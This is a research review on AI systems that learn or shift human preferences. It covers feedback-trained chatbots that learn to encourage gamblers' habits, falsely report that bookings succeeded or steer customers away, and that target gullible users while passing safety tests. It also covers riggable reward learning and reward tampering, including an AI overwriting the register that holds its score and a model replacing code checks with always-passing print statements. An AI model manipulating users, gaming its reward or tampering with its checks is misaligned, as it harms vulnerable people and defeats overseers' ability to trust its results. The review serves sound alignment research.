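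The network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change. It also reproduced the natural shift in 1,000 users' preferences. This second test was easier than it sounds, because half of the network's training data came from a recommender that offered the equal-shares slate 80% of the time.

Recommenders trained against the network behaved much like those trained on the simulated users themselves, as the last two rows of the table show. The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the sum for the unpenalised recommender trained against it at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised one, 15.15, was close to the true 15.52. The network ranked the two correctly, but a company relying on it would have underestimated the damage. A likely reason is that the training data contained few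 interactions in which a recommender pushed steadily in one direction.

### Chatbots that learned to please their users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked whether training language models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would teach them to manipulate people. They used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write roughly 130,000 opening situations in four settings.

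| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, describes the problem | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the customer can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the customer out of it |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
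| Politics | A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model played the user and rated each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups and repeated the process. The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

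At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is implausible for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated the chatbot highly for harmful encouragement, and their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on it. The other users were independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their habits, while behaving properly with everyone else.

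The chatbot could also target gameable users without the notes. In a follow-up, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

#### Attempts to stop it

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this had little effect on the chatbot's behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Even without these examples, the tests failed to detect most of the problem. The harmful chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on sycophancy and toxicity, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original.

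They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. It instead learned to steer customers away from booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip, which is harder for a reviewer to object to.

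#### How much this says about changing preferences

Williams and colleagues describe their results as "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering". They think "tampering" fits cases where an AI changes a person deeply and lastingly, whereas their chatbots mostly exploited faults in how people give ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training readily produces manipulative strategies, but it is weaker evidence about whether chatbots learn to change what people want.

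These experiments also don't test the DR-MDP paper's prediction that incentives are stronger in long interactions. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not grow much. The researchers admit that some of the situations are artificial. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who take bad advice have a good experience.

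Scoring the chatbot by the user's starting preferences would have helped in some of the settings. The booking customer wants a ticket from the start, so a scorer that checked the booking system would give no reward for a false claim of success. It would also give none for admitting the error, so honesty and lying would score the same unless the customer's starting preferences included being told the truth. The gameable therapy user is a harder case because that user wants permission to drink or gamble before the conversation starts, and a scorer that applied this wish literally would reward the same encouragement. In the advice setting, the user is undecided, so the score would depend on what else the designers had written into the user's preferences, such as a wish to stay healthy.

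Williams and colleagues ran no tests with real users, partly for ethical reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test with real users, in which developers trained a reward model on users' feedback and used that model to train a chatbot. Positive feedback rose significantly in live trials, but the developers also reported that the method created ways to game the reward.

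### What later work changed

The most direct follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), narrows the 2024 result. The study adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users in each setting were gameable. The reward came from a model that predicted how satisfied the user would be, given the conversation and a desire written in advance, such as wanting to drink and looking for a reason to justify it. The desire stayed fixed, but the reward model scored only satisfaction, not whether the user benefited.

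They did measure manipulation. A separate model rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers compared the answers given to gameable users with those given to the others. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the other two settings larger models exploited them more, at +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another.)

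To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and gave both groups the same writing style. Larger models seem to act cautiously when a prompt makes the danger clear, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting signs of approval-seeking in a user's writing.

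Two models without safety training exploited gameable therapy users heavily, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all. The training method probably mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. The 2024 method picked the best-rated conversations out of 160, which let a rare harmful answer into the training data. A company can't count on the five-answer method to prevent manipulation, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern they found extends to models much larger than 14 billion parameters. Their reward judge also agreed poorly with a second model used to check it.

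#### Rewards that check a stored goal

Training assistants on simulated users has become common since 2024. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, describes rewards that range from a single signal for completing a task to separate reward models for qualities such as empathy. Only the task-completion signal resembles starting-preference scoring, because it can be based on a stored goal.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents eight environments, including both a reward similar to starting-preference scoring and the opposite kind. In the travel environment, a language model plays a customer with stored preferences, and the assistant has to ask about them and choose a suitable booking. Fixed rules decide whether the assistant is making progress, and the test score depends on whether its final choice is correct. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.14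 to as much as 0.51, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o without this training. But the customer's stored preferences never change, and the main results don't measure manipulation.

In the persuasion environment, the simulated user begins by strongly agreeing with a controversial claim, and the assistant earns one sixth of a point for each of the six steps it moves the user towards strong disagreement. Moving the user back earns nothing. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 before training and between 0.45 and 0.58 afterwards, depending on how the researchers shared the reward among turns. The main results do not distinguish good arguments from misleading ones. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, published in October 2026, examines models optimised to persuade, looking for lies, distortion and coercion, and compares ways of reducing these tactics without losing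 too much persuasiveness.

Another October 2026 paper, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, describes simulated users whose intent a language model writes before the conversation. A separate judge or the simulated user itself gives the reward after each turn, which makes it a form of real-time scoring. The reward doesn't measure whether the assistant fulfilled the intent. The paper compares the trained assistants on satisfaction and computation, not manipulation. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, chatbots that advised shoppers also earned ratings from simulated customers, but the researchers separately checked whether each purchase met a requirement written in advance.

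Researchers can also put a measure of manipulation into the reward. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) does this for deception, using four kinds of conversation, including one where a seller wants a buyer to visit a house and one where a charity worker asks for a donation. It compares several measures of deception with human judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to reduce deception. This reward penalises causing false beliefs but doesn't address how to treat an honest conversation that changes what somebody wants.

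#### Who plays the user

The model that plays the user can greatly change the result of a persuasion test. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports tests of an assistant trained in the UserRL environments, with several models playing the user. In the persuasion environment, the assistant moved the user 45% of the way to strong disagreement when GPT-5.6 played the user, 22% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 9% with Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 refused to play a person being persuaded, so its conversations scored zero and are not evidence about the assistant. An experiment on preference manipulation would have the same problem, because even a badly designed reward will look safe if the simulated user is stubborn.

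Simulated users may also be less helpful than people. Qian and colleagues had human players replace GPT-4o in a game where the assistant guesses what the other player is thinking of, and the score of their smaller trained model rose from 0.61 to 0.78. GPT-4o usually answered only yes, no or maybe, while people volunteered hints. The result is encouraging for moving assistants from simulated users to people, although a guessing game gives the assistant little reason to influence anyone. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) presents itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's later work with humans. Most earlier projects had just prompted a language model to act as the user.

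### The missing experiment

No published study found so far compares an AI trained only on users' starting preferences with an otherwise identical AI trained under real-time scoring, in a setting where the AI can change those preferences. The news-service experiment by Farquhar and colleagues came close, but it used the original preferences only in its selection step. In the studies with users simulated by language models, either the reward depends on the user's satisfaction or the assistant can't change the stored goal.

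Such a test could use the 2022 recommender, which already has all the necessary parts: shifting tastes, a true record of the initial tastes, and a measure of natural drift. It would require retraining the recommender with ν₁ set to 1 and ν₂ set to 0. Carroll and colleagues report that each of their training runs took less than half an hour on a laptop.

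## What if the starting preferences must be learned?

Even a clean result from that experiment would depend on the simulation's record of each user's initial tastes. No such record exists for real people, so an AI that works for them has to estimate their starting preferences from what they say and do.

If the AI must learn the starting preferences, it may be able to influence the evidence so that its estimate favours something easy to supply. It may also misread evidence that nobody has influenced.

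### Choosing whom to ask

Value reinforcement learning, the 2016 design that treats reward as evidence about a fixed utility function, covered only one action and one reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied an agent that learns its reward function over many steps while already acting on it. In their running example, a child asks one parent for career advice, hears "banker" or "doctor", and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the reward function R_B, which favours banking, gives the child 10, and R_D, which favours medicine, gives 1. The child's expected reward depends on what the child already knows about the parents:

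| What the child knows | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

In the last row, the child picks a career by picking a parent, and no learning takes place.

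Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process ρ as a rule that gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R once the agent has a complete history h of its actions and observations. The average reward function after that history is

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R.

The process is unriggable if the expected value of this average,

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h),

is the same for every policy π, starting from any partial history h_m. Here ξ stands for the agent's initial beliefs about its environment. If any policy can shift the expected value, the process is riggable. When the parents are sure to disagree, asking the mother gives R_B and asking the father gives R_D. In the other two rows, either question gives ½R_B + ½R_D on average.

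Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. The right reward function must depend only on which environment μ the agent is in, and the history may matter only as evidence about μ. In symbols, there must be a fixed rule η such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

If the parents always agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world that either of them can reveal. If they answer independently, no rule can assign the right reward to each world. Consider a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Asking the mother makes the child certain of R_B, and asking the father makes the child certain of R_D, so both rewards would have to be right in the same world, which is a contradiction.

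An AI can rig the learning process without changing anyone's mind. Suppose it has to ask a gardener whether to grow tomatoes or leave the soil bare, and it knows that the gardener says "tomatoes" in the morning and "bare soil" in the evening, when tired. An AI that gets credit for following the answer will ask in the evening, because leaving the soil bare is easier. The gardener's moods are unaffected, but the AI has chosen which answer is recorded as the starting preference. Armstrong and colleagues mention a simpler case, in which a program asks a user for a password and benefits when the user types the right one, so it has a reason to tell the user the password.

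### How the two properties relate

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent can't expect the evidence it gathers to move its beliefs about the world in a particular direction. If the reward function depends only on the world, as it does in an uninfluenceable process, the same is true of the agent's beliefs about the reward function.

The converse holds in a weaker form. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same average reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is best under both. For the parents who answer independently, the equivalent process assigns 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to the world where both say "banker", and ½R_B + ½R_D to each world where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell whether the father agrees, so the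 child averages the two functions and gets R_B, as it should be. But neither parent ever recommended 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, so the equivalence doesn't show whether the process tracks what anybody wants.

Their chess example shows what can go wrong with a process that is unriggable but influenceable. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap which goal each result gives it, without changing which side it will play. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because it will then always want its own side to lose, and losing on purpose is easier than winning.

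A riggable process can be even worse, because the agent may give up reward under every goal it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better under both reward functions, giving 10 points instead of 9 under R_B and 1 instead of 0 under R_D. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, because that gives 9 points under R_B instead of 1 under R_D. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

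The researchers tested the example on a small grid, with 1,000 training runs for each setting. Money lay one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that had asked nobody treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. They compared the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, which used whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her.

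| What the agent knows | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
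| The parents agree | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for an assistant that learns what people want. The agent didn't ask because it could predict the answer perfectly. As long as nobody had told it "doctor", it could credit itself with half the value of the money.

### What the person would have said

The counterfactual agent uses a remedy that works for any learning process, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If an AI is told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what that function is. If the function is whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the AI can write its own. If the function is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the AI on, the AI again has no influence, because putting its own note in the envelope doesn't change what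 would otherwise have been there.

Suppose an AI has been interacting with a person for an hour. Scoring by starting preferences uses what the person wanted at the beginning of that hour. Scoring by the natural preference shift uses what they would want now if the AI had not been involved, because they may have changed their mind for reasons unrelated to the AI. Designers can therefore choose which moment's preferences to use, as well as protect those preferences from the AI's influence.

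Formally, the designers pick a default policy π and define the probability of each reward function in environment μ as

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

For each environment μ, this method averages the conclusions that the original learning process would draw from the histories the default policy would produce there. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula and affect only how much the agent learns about μ.

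Everitt and Hutter call the default a safe policy and apply it to a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds where the agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks and a user corrects it when the agent visits. If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent can predict that the user would switch its goal to diamonds. It then collects diamonds, even if it never visits the user. It has no reason to avoid the user, unlike an agent that rates its plans by its current reward function and foresees the correction.

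This approach works only if the person would reveal the relevant preferences under the safe policy, which may not happen. Suppose the tea-making robot's safe policy is to stand still. The person would then never have to shout at it for stepping towards the cat, so the order to stop isn't among the things they would have said. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

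The agent also has to predict a conversation that never took place. With a simulated agent, designers can run the safe policy on a copy and record the answers. With a person, the agent has to infer them, and Everitt and Hutter say it can if the causes behind the person's answers are stable, learnable and the same in the real and imagined cases. These conditions are hard to meet when the person has already spent a year with the AI.

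Everitt and Hutter also describe direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the user's intended reward function and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about it. Both designs give the agent an incentive to seek more information, which is usually good, though they note that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. Another weakness of direct learning is that the designers have to specify how likely a user with given preferences is to behave in a given way, because the agent never observes the preferences and so can't learn this from data.

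### The heroin model

Stuart Armstrong, the lead researcher on the 2020 paper, had earlier published a small example of what happens when that rule is wrong. In *Heroin model*, an AI chooses whether to force heroin on a person, who then responds in one of five ways, ranging from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The person will desperately seek more if forced to take it, and will mildly avoid it otherwise.

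The AI treats the person's utility function as a fact it cannot change. It considers simple functions, such as U(−−), which represents a strong wish to avoid heroin. It also considers compound functions, such as U(++,−), under which the person strongly wants heroin if the AI has forced it on them and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise.

| Utility function | Value if the AI forces heroin | Value if it does not |
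|---|---|---|
| U(−−) | −2 | 2 |
| U(−) | −1 | 1 |
| U(++) | 2 | −2 |
| U(++,−) | 2 | 1 |

At first the AI knows little about people but has sensible beliefs. It gives U(−−) and U(−) a probability of 0.45 each and spreads the remaining 0.1 over everything else. Even if all of that 0.1 went to U(++), the expected value of forcing heroin would be 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and the expected value of refraining would be 1.15, so the AI leaves the person alone.

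Now suppose the AI learns exactly how people react in both cases before it acts. It assumes that people act rationally on their utility functions, so it needs a function under which someone strongly seeks heroin after a forced dose and mildly avoids it otherwise. Only U(++,−) fits. Forcing heroin is now worth 2 and refraining 1, so the AI forces it on the person.

The AI predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, but its rule for inferring wants from behaviour is wrong, because heroin produces the craving whatever the person wanted before. Under the correct rule, craving after a forced dose would not be evidence of what the person wants, so the AI would keep its original beliefs. More observation won't reveal the error, because any behaviour fits some compound utility function. Armstrong concludes that getting better at predicting people makes this AI behave worse.

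The AI in this example can't rig the learning process, because the utility function it believes in depends only on how people are, not on its own choice. An uninfluenceable learning process can still lead an AI to do what anyone else would call manipulation, because the definition of "uninfluenceable" requires only that the AI can't steer its conclusions, not that the conclusions are right.

Learning from what the person would have done without the AI's influence helps in this case. If the safe policy is to leave the person alone, the only relevant evidence is that the person mildly avoids heroin. That rules out U(−−) and leaves U(−), with an initial weight of 0.45, and compound functions with a combined weight of at most 0.1. U(−) therefore has a probability of at least 0.45/0.55 = 9/11. Forcing heroin is worth at most 9/11 × (−1) + 2/11 × 2 = −5/11, and refraining is worth 1, so the AI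 refrains. This calculation isn't in Armstrong's post. It works because the choice of safe policy already includes the judgement that cravings after a forced dose don't count.

#### What behaviour leaves open

A commenter on *Heroin model* raised an objection that somewhat weakens its conclusion. The person never gets to choose whether the AI administers heroin, so subtracting 1,000 from the value of every outcome that follows a forced dose wouldn't change the person's behaviour, but it would make the AI refrain. The evidence can't show whether the person's values include this penalty, so the AI's choice depends on its starting assumptions, and the model doesn't imply that it must force the drug.

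Armstrong replied that the AI might take the strength of the craving as a sign of high reward. The commenter asked why a strong craving shouldn't instead be a sign of misery without the drug, and Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. Another commenter imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms, so only addicts have a reason to take it.

The two sides disagreed about what the AI would do, but both accepted that behaviour can't show whether a change reveals an existing want or creates a new one. Armstrong gave a harmless example with the same structure, in which the AI gives someone a single sock and the person then looks for another. The designers have to build that distinction into the model.

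### The smoker and the rock

Simulated agents are useful here because the designers know the correct rule for each one. They can write an agent that wants one thing and does another, and score the AI by what the agent wants. It is less clear whether they will write the right agents.

A reader of Aiyen's post described a smoker who wants to quit but finds it hard. An AI that trained mostly with agents who do what they want, or who grumble about things they like, will conclude that the smoker wants to keep smoking and complain about it. The reader argued that people have preferences about their preferences, and that an AI needs a model of human mistakes as well as human goals.

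Aiyen joked that a human psychologist might reach the same conclusion, then offered two solutions. One was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The other was to treat the smoker as wanting both relief from the craving and freedom from the harm. A powerful AI could then suppress the withdrawal symptoms or cure lung cancer. Aiyen admitted that a weaker one might simply keep the smoker supplied.

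When agents' behaviour doesn't reveal their starting preferences, the AI's policy depends on the mix of agents in training. Suppose two types of simulated agent smoke and complain in exactly the same way, but only one type wants to quit. The AI gains 1 point for helping an agent who wants to quit, loses 1 point for helping one who doesn't, and gets 0 for doing nothing. The best policy is to help whenever more than half of the agents who behave this way want to quit. If the designers set that share at 30%, the AI learns to leave such smokers alone, and it will do the same with people, whatever the true share is. The designers' guess about how many smokers want to quit becomes part of the AI's policy, even though no one wrote it down as a rule.

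The simulated Sisyphus who enjoys rolling his rock uphill poses a similar puzzle. An AI that watches him repeatedly roll the rock up a hill can't tell from this alone whether he loves rolling it or wants it to reach the top. If he wants arrivals, vibrating the rock at the summit helps him. Aiyen allowed for this possibility, since Sisyphus may roll the rock only because he can't vibrate it. If he wants to roll it, vibrating it makes him worse off, but a reward based on arrivals would still count it as a success.

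Offering Sisyphus a machine that lifts the rock for him would distinguish the two possibilities. He would accept it if he cared about getting the rock to the top and refuse it if he cared about rolling it. Designers can put such tests into a simulation and teach the AI to try a small, reversible offer before making a large change. With people, the offer can itself alter what they want, as the sock did, so the AI needs some idea of which offers are safe before it has learned the person's preferences.

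### Leaving the simulation

The reader rvnnt, who doubted that prediction should earn reward, also questioned Aiyen about what happens after training. An AI too weak to model human-level minds can't learn human values, and one strong enough to model them would be unsafe to train before it had learned them. Designers would therefore have to keep the AI weak in the simulation and let it become more capable afterwards. By then it would no longer have the simulation's reward function, and rvnnt asked what would replace it.

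Aiyen hoped that an AI well trained in learning values would use that skill to guide its further learning. Even if its model of human values stopped improving, the AI could keep learning about the world and use that model to score its actions. rvnnt thought it was obviously a terrible idea to let an AI with an imperfect, frozen model of human values grow into a superintelligence. Results from Opryshko and colleagues give this objection some support, since the frozen reward estimates they tested failed where they contained errors. Aiyen's plan would let the AI act on a large scale only after it had learned human values, so designers would have to judge when it had finished learning them.

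The alternative is to let people keep correcting the AI while it works. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that an uninfluenceable one requires designers to define a great deal in advance. Even the rule "do what your parent says" needs a definition of a parent and of asking.

Everitt and Hutter propose a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever change its method of learning. If the method turns out badly, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. It would behave like the robot that ignores its coming correction and leaves the door open. Designers don't have to foresee every fault in the learning process, which makes this the more realistic of the two for work with people,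 though nobody in this exchange had tested it.

#### Why prediction is a poor substitute

One score still available after deployment is how accurately the AI predicts what a person will do next, which it can check a moment later without access to the person's mind. Engineers who no longer have the simulation's reward function may be tempted to use this score instead.

One reason not to reward prediction is the heroin model, in which the AI predicted perfectly and still chose the injection. Another is rvnnt's worry, raised about training, that such rewards would lead an AI to simulate people in horrible situations. According to rvnnt, people underrate this danger because they imagine simulations that resemble their own experiences, and people spend their lives steering towards situations they like. Situations drawn without that bias would mostly be bad, even if nobody chose them out of cruelty.

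Aiyen's second score, for fulfilling the person's values, may not prevent this if fulfilment has diminishing returns. Once the AI has done nearly everything it can for the person, more computing power adds almost nothing to this score, so even a small reward for prediction is enough to make the AI use that power for prediction instead. A person who cares about the simulated people would lower the AI's score for this. In the simulation, the scorer can find that objection in the stored preferences, but after deployment it counts only if the AI's estimate of the person's preferences includes it.

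#### Evidence that the skill carries over

Another reader doubted that a general skill of learning values, acquired with programs, would extend to human values. Steven Byrnes worried that designers would program the simulated characters badly and that the AI would learn odd lessons from them. Aiyen put some trust in variety and in adversarial training, which seeks out the cases an AI handles worst. For instance, if the AI had never met an agent whose wants depend on its own inner state, the adversary would find that gap and produce such an agent. But the adversary can only produce agents that the simulation can represent.

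The guessing-game assistant of Qian and colleagues and the hindsight-trained shopping chatbot of Liang and colleagues both learned from simulated users and then did well with people. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the researchers knew what the person wanted, either the answer to a game or an assigned requirement. The studies show that helpfulness towards a stated or discoverable goal can carry over from simulated users to people. They don't test whether an AI can tell what people want when they act against their own wishes, as the smoker does.

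Some language models were far easier to persuade than others when simulating users, so an AI's estimate of how easily people change their minds may depend on which model its designers used.

### Testing instead of training

Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposes using simulation mainly to test agent designs, much as engineers test cars and nuclear weapons, whereas Aiyen would use it to train an AI against stored preferences. Small societies of agents would grow up in a simulated world, where they would learn, cooperate and compete. Researchers would look for designs whose agents come to adopt and pursue the values of others, then improve the designs and repeat the test with more capable agents.

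Human judges score the agents by watching situations in which an agent's choice matters a good deal to the others, and they can also inspect its thoughts and memories. Researchers then train narrower AI systems to predict the judges' ratings, to cover many more cases. The agents don't know they are being judged and aren't trained on the scores, so they can't learn to flatter their judges the way Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to flatter their simulated users. Some selection pressure toward misleading designs remains, because researchers who keep the best-scoring designs also keep any that happen to look better than they are.

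Cannell expects alignment scores to fluctuate as an agent develops. An agent has to start with the selfish aim of gaining abilities, much as a child does, and the hard part is balancing that aim against concern for others. He therefore wants many evaluations, with a final one after an agent has won decisive power over its world. In one scenario, the winner can give up its own life to revive all the other agents and empower them permanently, or it can keep power for itself.

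Cannell presents empowerment as an alternative target to values, which could avoid some of the trouble with learning preferences. An AI can help people by increasing their power to get what they want, whatever that is. It would not need to decide whether the smoker really wants to quit, since it could make both quitting and smoking easier to choose. It would also gain less from changing people's tastes, because a score based on what people can do doesn't directly depend on what they like. But empowerment and values can conflict when a person would rather have a particular result than more choices.

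Cannell also argues that advanced AI built with deep learning will resemble the human brain and grow up on human language and culture, so its minds will be familiar. If so, a design that produces kind agents in a simulated society is more likely to produce an AI that is kind to people. Cannell's proposal relies on this prediction about future systems more heavily than Aiyen's does.

In another of Cannell's tests, researchers wait until the end of the simulation, copy out all the agents other than the winners, including dead ones, and ask each which of several finished worlds it would prefer to live in. This measures what the winners did for the other agents without anyone having to specify what those agents wanted. But if the copies come from the end of the run, the vote is after-the-fact scoring, and an agent whose tastes the winner had changed would vote for the winner's world. Researchers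 could avoid this by saving copies before the contest begins and asking those copies to choose among the finished worlds.

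## Will an AI trained this way pursue the preferences or the score?

Suppose the designers get the scoring right, so that the scorer applies the gardener's stored starting preferences to the real plot and the AI earns nothing by talking the gardener into liking bare soil. Aiyen concluded that an AI trained this way would have no inclination to manipulate anyone. Byrnes thought this didn't follow, and they debated it in a series of comments.

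Byrnes argued that after training, an AI might become able to wirehead itself, wirehead the agent it serves, or copy itself onto rented computers. Whether it wanted to do any of these would depend on its picture of the world and on what training had happened to reinforce. He saw this as a reason to think the proposal incomplete, though he allowed that it might still be a useful part of a solution.

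Aiyen answered that wireheading the simulated agent shouldn't be an effective strategy, because the score depends on what the agent valued beforehand. Byrnes asked in reply whether the AI could tamper with the simulation during training. If it can, the designers have to explain how they will deliver the intended reward to an AI that is rewriting the computer's memory and might delete the record of the reward. If it can't, it has no experience of tampering and has to guess whether tampering is a good plan. The designers may be right that tampering shouldn't be effective, but the AI could still guess wrong and do it.

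Aiyen compared the AI to AlphaGo, which doesn't draw smiley faces on the go board because nothing rewards it for doing so. But AlphaGo could only choose moves, so we can infer little from its behaviour about a system that acquires new kinds of action. Drawing a smiley face also has nothing to do with winning at go, whereas overwriting the score produces the number that training uses.

Byrnes then pointed out that learners pick up odd goals by accident. For example, some people want to carry a rabbit's foot, though nothing in evolution or modern life makes one worth carrying. He attributes this to credit assignment, the process by which a learner works out which earlier events led to a reward. But his main example doesn't depend on such accidents.

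### Register 7

The simulation runs on a server. At the end of each episode, the training program calculates the simulated agent's final utility from its starting preferences and stores the result in a memory location, register 7. Training uses the stored number as the reward. Byrnes described two goals the AI might learn:

- maximise the agent's final utility, as calculated from its starting preferences
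- maximise the number in register 7

Let h be the full history of an episode, U_θ(h) the utility that preferences θ give it, and m(h) the number in the register at the end. As long as the AI can't reach the register,

m(h) = U_θ₀(h)

for every history that can occur. With the gardener's numbers from earlier, and 1,000 as an invented maximum for the register, the options look like this:

| Action | Score by starting preferences | Number in register 7 |
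|---|---|---|
| Grow tomatoes | 8 | 8 |
| Persuade the gardener to like bare soil | 0 | 0 |
| Write 1,000 into the register (impossible in training) | 0 | 1,000 |

During training, an AI that cares about the gardener's utility and one that cares about the register both grow tomatoes and score 8, and training reinforces the same behaviour in both. If they later gain access to the register, the first keeps growing tomatoes, while the second writes 1,000 in the register and leaves the plot bare.

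Changing the preferences in the formula doesn't help, because the program copies whatever utility it calculates into the register. The designers could add a wish for honesty, or use the gardener's preferences at the end instead of the start, but U_θ(h) − m(h) would stay at zero for any θ. Training could favour one goal over the other only if it included a history where the difference was not zero, and a secure simulation contains none. Even giving the gardener a strong wish that nobody touch register 7 wouldn't help. Nobody can touch it in training, so an AI that cares only about the register never loses points for violating that wish.

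A wider variety of simulated agents rules out goals that suit only some agents, but it doesn't separate serving an agent's preferences from raising the score, because both goals fit every episode. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models. It calls a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader (the process that scores it) rewards. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader rewards earns high reward in any new training environment, so training doesn't penalise it.

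If the reward doesn't favor either goal, other factors will determine which one the AI learns, such as which is easier for a network to represent. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that seeking reward is a plausible result because it is one simple goal that applies everywhere. Serving whichever agent is present may be about as simple, at least in a simulation built around that task.

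There are also more than two candidates. According to Redwood Research, an AI might seek the reward for the whole episode, or only the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of later rewards:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, an AI that pursues the preferences behaves identically to one that pursues the score. An AI might also seek influence after deployment and give up reward to get it. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any of these goals will emerge.

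### Letting the AI try to tamper

The designers could supply the missing history by letting the AI tamper during training. But if training really reads the reward from register 7, an AI that writes 1,000 there receives a reward of 1,000, and training reinforces the tampering. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately set up a similar situation by giving a language model write access to the code that tested its programs. The model learned to replace the checks with print statements that always passed.

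Suppose training reads the true score from register 8, which the AI can't reach, and register 7 holds a decoy copy. Writing 1,000 into register 7 then earns nothing, so training discourages an AI from caring about register 7 itself. But an AI that cares about whichever number training reads learns only that the number isn't in register 7, so decoys can leave that goal in place.

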